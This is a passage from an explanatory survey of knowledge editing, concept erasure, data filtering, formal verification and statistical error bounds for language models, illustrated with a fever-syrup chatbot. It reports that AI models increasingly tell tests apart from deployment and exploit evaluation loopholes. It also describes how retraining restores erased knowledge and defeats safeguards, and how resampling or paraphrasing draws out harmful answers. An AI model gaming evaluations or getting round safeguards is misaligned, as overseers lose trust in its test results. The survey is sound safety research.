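| Sugar-free version | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Bandage | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.33, −0.33) |

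Because the bandage is not on the protected list, the edit now changes its value, which ROME had left unchanged. If the supplier protected both products, it could not edit the syrup, because with only two dimensions any change to W would alter the value for at least one of the protected products.

Real layers have a similar conflict. Fang and colleagues built K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, and that many keys rarely leave any direction completely unused. Their software therefore treats a direction as unused if the protected keys' use of it measures below 0.01, so preservation is nearly exact in practice.

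This mathematical guarantee covers only the values that one layer produces for the chosen keys. A reworded question can produce a slightly different key, and the chatbot's answer also depends on other tokens and layers. A supplier could prove that the stored value for the sugar-free version had not changed in that layer, but could not conclude from this that the chatbot would always give the right dose for it.

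After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9% and a paraphrase score of 94.2%, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. Its neighbourhood score was 67.9%, above MEMIT's 51.6% but below the unedited model's 89.5%, so many answers about similar subjects had changed even with the projection.

### Letting the model finish its answer

Most of these scores came from tests that overstated how well editing worked. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited a model to correct its wrong answers to questions, then let it answer freely. They built a set of 19,249 questions from three standard collections. Across six editing methods, Llama-2-7b-chat answered an average of 38.5% of the edited questions correctly, while earlier studies had reported about 96%. ROME achieved 58.5%, and a method called GRACE achieved 1.2%.

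The new questions were slightly harder, but most of the gap came from how earlier researchers scored the answers. On CounterFact itself, the average score across methods and models fell from 96.5% to 55.7% when only the evaluation changed.

One problem is teacher forcing, in which the test gives the model the correct earlier tokens as it predicts each new one. Suppose the right answer is "5 ml every six hours". If the model predicts "10" first, the test replaces it with "5" before the next prediction. The model can then get the rest right and receive most of the marks, even though a parent asking for the dose would see an answer that starts with "10".

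The test also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. An edited model might write "5 ml, or 10 ml if the fever is high", and the test would score only "5 ml". In one real example, the right answer was "April 1st", and the model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B finish its answers, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Adding ordinary task instructions to the prompt raised the rate to 55.6%, because the model was then better at stopping.

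The older tests also repeated the prompt used for the edit and gave credit for partly correct answers. Yang and colleagues had another language model judge complete answers and confirmed that its judgements agreed with human judgements more closely than exact matching did.

After 1,000 edits in sequence, the average success rate dropped to about 10%. Ordinary further training of a limited part of the model did best, averaging 40.5%, but it preserved only 0.4% to 20.4% of answers to unrelated questions, depending on the model. GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate module, preserved all the unrelated answers but corrected only about 2% of the edited ones. If a supplier reports only that an edit left other answers unchanged, the edit may have done almost nothing.

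### Preserving general ability

A later method did much better under this stricter evaluation. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, try to preserve the model's overall performance instead of each value in a layer. They choose a reference set of texts and estimate how much a change to the weights, Δθ, would increase the model's average error on it:

increase in error ≈ ½ Δθᵀ G Δθ

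G describes curvature, which is how quickly the error rises as the weights move in each direction. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 0.01. Moving the first by 0.1 increases the error by about 0.5, while moving the second by 0.1 increases it by about 0.00005. CrispEdit trains the model on the new facts but removes the high-curvature part of every step, so here it would change only the second weight.

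Ikram and colleagues proved that, for a single layer, their condition allows every change that AlphaEdit's does, and usually many more. But it guarantees less, because the value for an individual fact may change as long as the average error hardly does. The formula is also an approximation that works best for small changes, and the software has to estimate G.

The researchers made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct using ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

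| Method | Edited questions right, with instructions | Edited questions right, without instructions | MMLU | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 73.5% | – |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.9% | 0% | 9 h 27 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 45.5% | 7 h 19 min |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 76.0% | 4 min |

MEMIT reduced the model's MMLU score to roughly the level of guessing. CrispEdit preserved general ability almost completely, even with a reference set of only 100 texts, but it still failed on about one in five edited questions with instructions and more than two in five without them. A version for sequential edits scored 71.1% and 72.8%.

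The results for AlphaEdit conflict with those of Fang and colleagues, who reported that it maintained general ability after 3,000 edits. They conflict even on MMLU, a test both teams used. Each team was comparing its own method with rivals, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Neither result rules out damage to a model's knowledge of a specific fact. For example, a chatbot could keep its MMLU score of 69.5% but start giving the wrong dose of a medicine that MMLU doesn't cover.

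### Facts that follow from the edit

A new fact usually changes others. Suppose a child takes the syrup four times a day, and the dose changes from 10 ml to 5 ml. A 100 ml bottle now lasts five days instead of two and a half. If the supplier edits only the dose, the chatbot may give the right amount but still tell the parent to buy twice as many bottles as the child needs.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these further changes ripple effects and introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark for them. In its tests, prominent editing methods often failed to update the facts that followed from an edit. The benchmark covers only a small fraction of possible ripple effects. It leaves out those that need more than two steps of reasoning, and it relies on Wikidata, a public database that is incomplete.

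A perfect locality score shows that the edit left unrelated facts alone, but some related facts need to change, and the supplier must decide which. For example, correcting the dose for a four-year-old may also require changes to overdose warnings and to advice about a second medicine with the same ingredient. A complete test would need a list of all such consequences, and nobody has one for open-ended medical questions.

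### Erasing a concept

Removing a subject one fact at a time has a similar difficulty, since the developer would have to list every fact about it. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced PISCES to remove a whole concept, such as Harry Potter or uranium. The method uses the fact that an MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors:

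MLP(x) = Σ aᵢvᵢ

The strengths aᵢ depend on the text x, but the vectors vᵢ are part of the weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on MLP outputs can therefore also split these vectors into features. PISCES works as follows.

1. For each feature, the software calculates which words it makes more or less likely. It selects features with many words related to the concept and few unrelated ones, and a person checks the selection.
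2. It runs the autoencoder on every MLP vector and measures how strongly the selected features appear in it.
3. For each feature, it selects the vectors where the feature reaches at least a fraction τ of its greatest strength.
4. In those vectors, it sets the feature to −μ times its greatest strength, so that they now push the model away from the concept.
5. It rebuilds the vectors from their features and writes them into the model in place of the originals.

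If a feature's greatest strength is 10, τ is 0.4 and μ is 1.5, the software edits every vector where the feature has a strength of 4 or more, and sets that strength to −15. With a lower τ, the software would edit more vectors, but each reconstruction adds a small error, and many small errors can damage unrelated knowledge.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts and asked 50 questions about each. They also tested similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's score. RMU and ELM are unlearning methods that train the model further.

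| Method | Questions about the concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Questions about the concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |
| RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% | 103.1% |
| MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 92.8% | 100.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6% | 77.2% | 80.7% | 102.3% |

PISCES worked best when the autoencoder had clear features for the concept, as it did for golf and baseball. It worked less well for uranium, which had no clear features. The method edits only MLPs, although attention may also store some knowledge.

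A newer comparison, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), found smaller differences between methods. It tested eight concepts with open-ended questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy after erasure was 5.3% with PISCES, 4.8% with RMU and 5.5% with another method, CRISP. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, CRISP did best, lowering accuracy to 2.5%, compared with 6.5% for PISCES and 8.2% for RMU.

### Knowledge that comes back

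The last column of the PISCES table shows that most of the knowledge was recoverable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained each edited model further on text about the concept, excluding passages that answered the test questions. A model that originally answered 80 of 100 questions correctly would answer about 6 after PISCES and about 52 after retraining. With RMU, it would answer about 7 after editing and about 75 after retraining.

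The retraining text did not contain the answers, so most of them probably came from knowledge that had stayed in the weights. The earlier methods had mainly stopped the model from expressing it. PISCES was clearly better on Llama, but almost two-thirds of the original performance still returned. On Gemma, PISCES's score after retraining was 51.5%, about the same as MEMIT's 52.1%, although MEMIT had done far more damage to similar subjects.

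A low score straight after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge has gone. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then retrain the model and the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer that keeps the weights private can control who retrains it, but the developer's own updates may still bring the knowledge back.

Retraining can undo the removal even when it doesn't involve the removed subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A pharmacy that adapted an open model to its own style could accidentally undo the supplier's safeguards, and might also take on legal duties by modifying the model.

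### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats by filtering related text out of the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data. For safety, they tested the models with questions about related but less dangerous biology.

Their filter first looked for documents with at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Another version passed some of them to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities on standard tests.

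The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Developers' earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also did not restore the knowledge. This suggests that it is much harder to teach a model something it never learned than to restore knowledge it learned and then had suppressed.

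The researchers caution that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, so obtaining suitable text may be harder. Making the dataset and tests for this kind of research cost more than $200,000. Their attacks also give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could recover. The models were fairly weak for their size, and most tests were multiple-choice, so the result may not hold for a leading chatbot.

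Filtering also has limits that more training data or better filters may not remove. Filtered models could still answer a question when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made this harder, and adding it to a filtered model strengthened the defence against several attacks, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and put such a passage in the prompt. Filtering seems to work less well against general tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency from many kinds of text.

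Researchers also tried to replace dangerous knowledge with false information by adding altered scientific documents to the training data. This did not improve on data filtering alone and often increased the models' scores on the biology questions, possibly because the false documents made the models more familiar with the subject, which improved their guesses.

Filtering is poorly suited to correcting a dose. The supplier would have to train a new model, and removing every text that gives the wrong dose would not teach it the right one. A model's ability to use information in its prompt weakens filtering as a defence against misuse, but it is helpful here. The supplier's software can insert the current leaflet into the prompt whenever a parent asks about the syrup. The chatbot may still misread the leaflet, but when the dose changes, the supplier can replace the document without changing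 the weights.

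## Mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour

A test after an edit covers only the questions someone chose to ask, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. To prove something about a model, a developer needs an exact specification of what the model should do, a mathematical description of the model (for a neural network, its weights and the formulas that use them), and a sound checking procedure, meaning one that never accepts a false claim. A sound procedure may fail to prove something true, but anything it does prove holds for the model as described.

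### Checking every input

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a task with a very simple specification. They trained transformers to read K numbers, each from 0 to 63, and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. For K = 4, they trained 151 of them from different random starting points.

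Their proofs all establish a statement of the form

average of f(l, M(t)) ≥ b

where t is an input, M(t) is the model's answer, l is the right answer and f is a scoring rule. Here f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every input counts equally, so b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input. With K = 4 there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, and running them all takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

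A modern AI chip can do that much work quickly, but each extra number multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. For K = 20, Gross and colleagues estimate 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about a billion trillion times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A chatbot has far more possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten tokens.

### Using a circuit to shorten the proof

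If researchers know how the model finds its answer, they can skip most of these inputs. Gross and colleagues found that their transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. If the input is 7, 12, 49 and 50, the model gives about 77% of its attention to 50, about 23% to 49 and almost none to 7 and 12, so 50 gets the highest score.

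The team used part of this knowledge in what it calls the cubic proof.

1. The attention head computes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers cannot mislead the model more than the worst of them could alone. To show that the model is right on 7, 12, 50 and 30, it is enough to check inputs such as 7, 7, 50, 30 and 12, 12, 50, 30, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other.
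2. The proof assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, so it doesn't have to check each order separately.
3. A program counts the inputs on which the model must be right. Dividing by the total gives b.

The number of cases now grows with 64³, or 262,144, instead of 64ᴷ. For K = 4, the proof takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31%. It leaves about 787,000 inputs unresolved. An average model gets only about 13,000 inputs wrong, so nearly all the unresolved answers are right, but the proof can't confirm them.

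Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, and those that need less computation rely on more of the explanation of how the model works. For instance, the model gives numbers far below the largest so little attention that a proof can assume the worst case for them without weakening its guarantee much.

| Proof for K = 4 | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
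| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Best type of sub-cubic proof | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same without one refinement | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The refinement in the last two rows deals with quantities that affect two parts of the model. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts it, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −10, because it uses y = 0 for the first part and y = 10 for the second. Separating out the shared quantity first avoids much of this underestimate, and here it doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

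The most heavily simplified proofs guaranteed only about 28%. They saved little computation overall because the team could not find a shorter way to verify the copying step.

For longer inputs, the cubic proof guaranteed accuracy of at least 94.1% for K = 5, 91.4% for K = 10 and 88.4% for K = 20, in under two minutes each. Its speed advantage over brute force therefore grows quickly with input length, but the bound weakens.

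### Tight bounds as a test of explanations

These proofs stay valid even if the researchers have misunderstood the model. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof uses the worst-case value, so a poor explanation lowers the bound but doesn't make it false. A tight bound from a short proof is therefore good evidence that the explanation is faithful.

Gross and colleagues tested this link by comparing models. Some of their proofs treat the model's attention scores as a single pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. Models that came closer to having only that pattern had tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. The relationship was loose, accounting for 41% of the variation between models in the clearest case.

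The method also helped with the rival explanations of networks trained on mathematical groups. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine any two of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which gives 14,400 pairs of inputs. From each explanation, they built an idealised network that follows it exactly. If the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and the real network's scores cannot differ enough from these to close that gap, the real network must also give the right answer.

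Wu and colleagues used their own explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The older explanation based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0% every time.

The new explanation also gave a bound of 0% for about half the networks. When the researchers inspected these, they discovered that many worked differently from the explanation. Experiments that intervene in a network were less revealing, giving mildly supportive results for the coset explanation even on a network where it could not be correct. Still, Wu and colleagues treat a low bound as only weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may be more pessimistic than necessary.

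### How small errors add up

Assuming the worst case keeps the proofs valid but makes them hard to extend. In the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, attention scores depend on a product of four matrices. After the team removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainder looked like random noise. In one model, this remainder could change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85.

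The researchers could find the true combined error only by multiplying the matrices, which was the computation they wanted to avoid. Bounding each matrix by its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector, gave an upper limit of about 43. A measure that takes less computation gave a limit of 2,732, too large to prove anything useful. Both calculations have to allow for the errors in all four matrices reinforcing one another, but the errors mostly cancel. Matrices of random numbers with a similar spread gave an error of about 1.3. A more careful technique lowered the limit to 5.67, still three times the true value.

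The problem gets worse with depth. If a layer can magnify a difference in its input by a factor of at most c, and the explanation of that layer adds an error of δ, the total error ε after layer ℓ satisfies

ε(ℓ) ≤ c × ε(ℓ−1) + δ

If each layer can at most double the error it receives (c = 2) and add 0.01 of its own (δ = 0.01), the bound on the total error is 0.07 after three layers and 10.23 after ten. When the right answer scores 5 points above the runner-up, the ten-layer bound is too loose to prove that it stays ahead, even if the actual error is tiny. With the same c and δ, the bound would be far larger for large language models, which often have dozens of layers.

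Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They suggest that researchers may have to accept arguments about typical errors instead of worst-case errors, and so lose the certainty of a proof.

### Models with MLPs

The transformers in that study had no MLPs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). The model adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and wraps round after 58, as a clock does after 12. They found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one from each neuron.

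This explanation let the researchers bound the MLP's error on all inputs without running the MLP on them. The proven upper bound on relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on which part of the calculation they examined. A bound of 1 or more would have been useless. The actual error was 0.03 to 0.05, so the bound was over ten times too high, even for a single MLP whose purpose the researchers understood well.

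People had to write each of these proofs by hand for one kind of model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate the work using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers from one shared set of features. The researchers tried it on a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds within an MLP layer, but none for the whole model.

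Much of the error arose because the proof assumes that one feature controls each neuron, when several features usually affect it. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this to 80% but made its reconstructions about 20% worse. A crosscoder trained this way is easier to reason about, but it does not necessarily match the model's behaviour more closely.

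### Proofs about small input changes

A separate field, neural network verification, doesn't require an explanation of the network. It usually proves something about the area around one input. A typical specification is that an image classifier must give the same answer for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from the original x by more than a small amount:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

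There are far too many such images to try, so the software calculates with ranges. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, with x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. It computes

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = b − a

Then a lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and b between 1.3 and 1.7, so y lies between 0.6 and 1.4. If the specification is that y must stay above 0.65, this range is too wide to settle whether the model meets it. The software can treat x₁ below 1.0 and x₁ above 1.0 as separate cases. In both cases y is at least 0.7, which proves that the model meets the specification. The true minimum is 0.8, but the calculation gives a lower figure because it doesn't account for a and b depending on the same inputs. Splitting further tightens the range, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

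Developers of these tools compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 13 tools and 3,618 problems. For each problem, a tool had to prove that a network had a given property or find an input that violated it, within a time limit and on rented cloud hardware. The networks ranged in size from about 100 weights to 138 million.

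| Benchmark | Task | Weights | Input values that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| cGAN | Generating images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 150,000 |

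Tools attempted networks of these sizes, but scored nothing for problems they could not settle in time. Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty. For example, the image generator has up to 68 million weights, but only five input values vary. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model by current standards, has almost 60 times as many weights as the largest network in the contest and about 100,000 times as many as the transformers in the ViT benchmark.

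Verification tools can be wrong. When scoring these tools, Ladner and colleagues awarded 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. They also tightened the rules on rounding. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Under the old rules, one tool could prove a property while another found a supposed violation of it, and both counted as correct. The new rules reduce this problem, but the running software may still handle a borderline input differently from the model in the proof.

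AI has made verifiers easier to build. A team used Anthropic's coding agent to write vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months. Because the competition penalises errors, vibecheck's result suggests that AI-written verifiers can already be reliable as well as fast.

Some researchers now apply verification to explanations. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about a transformer's attention from a single input to every input within a bounded range around it. For the pharmacy's chatbot, such a certificate might show that "four-year-old" stays among the three tokens with the most attention under any small change to the input vectors. But the certificate doesn't apply if a parent writes "my son started nursery last autumn" instead, because the vectors then change far more.

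### Scale-aware interpretability

If errors build up because a proof has to allow for every unexplained detail, one solution would be to show that most of those details cannot matter. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme to do the same for neural networks.

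They borrow from renormalisation, a set of methods for describing a physical system at different levels of detail. Each step averages out the finest details and adjusts the description so that it still predicts the large-scale measurements. With each step, some quantities become more important and others less. Physicists call the quantities that shrink in importance irrelevant, and can leave them out of a large-scale description.

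The programme has three aims for neural networks: to find the levels of detail that a network uses, to measure which features matter at each level, and to establish when an analyst can ignore finer detail. Greenspan and colleagues call the last condition separation of scales, and say it should yield guarantees or at least diagnostics. Sparse autoencoders already show a rough version of such levels when a larger autoencoder splits a feature into several narrower ones.

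Success could keep the total error small. If each step in the earlier calculation halved the incoming error instead of doubling it, new errors of 0.01 per step would never add up to more than 0.02, however many steps there were.

Neural networks may not be this orderly. In physics, distance or energy provides an obvious scale, but a language model has several candidates, such as the length of a passage or how strongly activations vary together. Greenspan and colleagues accept that a badly chosen scale could undermine the guarantees and make the description hard to interpret. A method that averages out small details could also remove the rare failures a safety analyst is looking for, such as a hidden trigger that has no effect on almost all text but completely changes the answer on one phrase. For now the programme is a research plan that developers cannot use to certify a model.

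### Guaranteed safe AI

Most of the proofs so far concern the numbers a network produces. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues propose proofs about the effects of an AI system on the world. Their approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate could also put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

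For the fever syrup, the specification might be that no child receives more than the safe daily amount of the drug. The world model would have to cover what parents do after reading an answer. They might measure 5 ml with a kitchen spoon, or give a second dose because they don't know a grandparent has already given one. If the world model leaves out the grandparent, a valid proof doesn't rule out a double dose.

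Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate world models for open-ended uses. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* cites the lack of such proofs for existing machines as evidence that the proofs are impractical. Even software alone is hard to verify. Gross and colleagues, who share the aim of verified AI, note that engineers have formally verified very few large software projects, and none comparable to a large transformer.

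Supporters can answer that proofs are missing partly because expert labour is expensive, and that AI is reducing this expense. The competition result for vibecheck supports this for verification software. But someone would still have to collect the facts that go into a world model, such as how often parents misread a measuring cup, and keep them up to date. The proposal therefore looks most promising for systems in controlled surroundings, where engineers can measure most of what matters, and least promising for a chatbot that anyone can consult about anything.

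### Specifying "true" and "harmless"

A more basic problem is that nobody can write down exactly what it means for an answer to be true or harmless, and better proof techniques would not solve it. The proofs of Gross and colleagues work for any scoring rule f with a formal definition. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, f takes one line to write. For a medical question, f would have to score every possible reply correctly, so writing it would require a complete and correct account of medicine and a way to interpret any sentence.

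In some fields, "true" has an exact definition. A program can check a mathematical proof line by line, or verify that a piece of code sorts a list. Statements about medicines, people and events have no such definition, so a proof could only show that they agree with a chosen reference. Harm is even harder to define, because acceptable answers can be harmful in combination. The chatbot might give the correct dose of the syrup in one conversation and of a cold remedy in another, and a user who took both could overdose because they contain the same drug.

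Developers can specify narrow properties of a model's behaviour, as they already do in aviation. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to prove such properties for networks that give pilots steering advice to avoid collisions. One standard property is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that the way is clear. This is easy to specify because the network takes five measurements, such as distance and speed, and outputs one of a few fixed instructions.

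The pharmacy could try something similar: "If a reply gives a dose of the syrup, the dose must match the leaflet for the child's age." To check this, a program has to work out the age from the conversation, where the parent may have written "she turns five in March", and recognise that "two teaspoons" means 10 ml. If it misreads either, it can approve a wrong dose. The rule avoids the word "harmless", which was too vague to specify, but the same vagueness remains in how the program should interpret the text.

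A pharmacy can remove this vagueness by changing the product so that the parent picks the medicine and the child's age from menus, and ordinary software copies the dose from a table. If there are 40 medicines and 18 ages, the supplier can check all 720 combinations in less than a second. The chatbot can still explain how to use the measuring cup, as long as the software stops it from stating a dose. This guarantees that the dose on the screen matches the table, but the guarantee depends on the software around the language model and would hold whichever model the supplier used.

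Because of this objection, no one can credibly promise to prove that a general chatbot is truthful or harmless. Narrow properties can still be proved, but the value of such proofs depends on how much of the possible harm they cover. The table guarantees the displayed dose for the age the parent selected, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from telling a parent that a child with a stiff neck and a high fever can wait until morning.

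## Statistical limits on error rates

A supplier that can't prove a property of its chatbot can still estimate an upper limit on how often the chatbot fails, by asking it a random sample of questions and counting the wrong answers. This method doesn't require access to the model's weights or activations, so a pharmacy that rents the model through an online interface can use it too.

### The rule of three

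Suppose a model fails on each question with probability p, and the failures are independent. The chance that it answers n questions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

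p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a supplier can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of tests. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or more, all 3,000 tests would pass at most 5% of the time. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

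At a million questions a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the supplier would need 3 million tests without a failure. If a pharmacist took 30 seconds to judge each answer, judging them all would take 25,000 hours.

Many researchers don't calculate such limits. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

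### What the rule assumes

The test questions must be a random sample of the questions that parents will ask, and each must add new information. If the supplier writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times, it has 3,000 prompts. But if the model tends to get all the versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the test gives little more information than 100 independent questions would, and the limit on the error rate is closer to 3 in 100.

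Whoever judges the answers must also recognise every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n.

The model must behave the same way during the test as in use. This is becoming harder to assume, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

### Users who search for failures

Some users break the first assumption on purpose by repeating or rewording a question until the model fails. The formula for clean tests also applies to these repeated attempts. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to some request, a user who sends the request 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

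In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models trained to be safe on 313 harmful requests. For each request, they took each model's most probable answer, then drew 10,000 random answers from the model. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Most probable answer only | 10,000 random answers |
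|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The requests contained no tricks to get around the models' safety training. These models are small, and a larger one may do better, but the single-answer test missed most of the risk.

Rewording had an even larger effect. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make the request more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase.

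A limit on the error rate that the supplier measures on ordinary parents' questions therefore doesn't apply to people who try to make the chatbot fail. The supplier needs a separate test for them, with a stated number of attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing that number in advance.

### Deleting doubtful claims

The share of long answers that are entirely correct can be low. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed deleting the doubtful claims from an answer and guaranteeing the rest. They adapted conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns any predictor's scores into statements with a known error rate.

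1. The supplier collects n typical questions, known as calibration data, and has the chatbot answer them. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. The software gives every claim a score, with higher scores for claims that are more likely to be right. One method is to have the model answer the same question five more times and count how many of the new answers support the claim.
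3. Pharmacists mark each claim as right or wrong. For each answer, the supplier records the score of the highest-scoring wrong claim, or the lowest possible score if every claim is right. Deleting all claims up to this score would leave only correct ones.
4. The supplier sorts the n recorded scores from lowest to highest. If α is the error rate it will accept, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
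5. When a parent asks a question, the software splits and scores the answer, deletes every claim at or below the threshold, and merges the rest into a new answer.

Suppose the supplier accepts an error rate of 20% and has nine calibration answers, with recorded scores of 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.47, 0.58, 0.70 and 0.90. The threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. If the chatbot tells a parent to give 10 ml (score 0.55) and to shake the bottle first (score 0.95), the software deletes the dose and keeps the advice about shaking.

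This works because the new answer is the same kind of answer as the nine old ones, so its highest-scoring wrong claim is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. In eight of those ten places, its score is no higher than the threshold, and the software deletes every wrong claim in the new answer.

### The formal guarantee and its cost

Mohri and Hashimoto proved that

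1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is correct) ≤ 1 − α + 1 ÷ (n + 1)

The lower limit holds for any model and any scoring method, even random scores, if the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Random draws from one population meet this condition. The proof also requires α to be at least 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a supplier needs at least 999 annotated answers to promise 99.9%.

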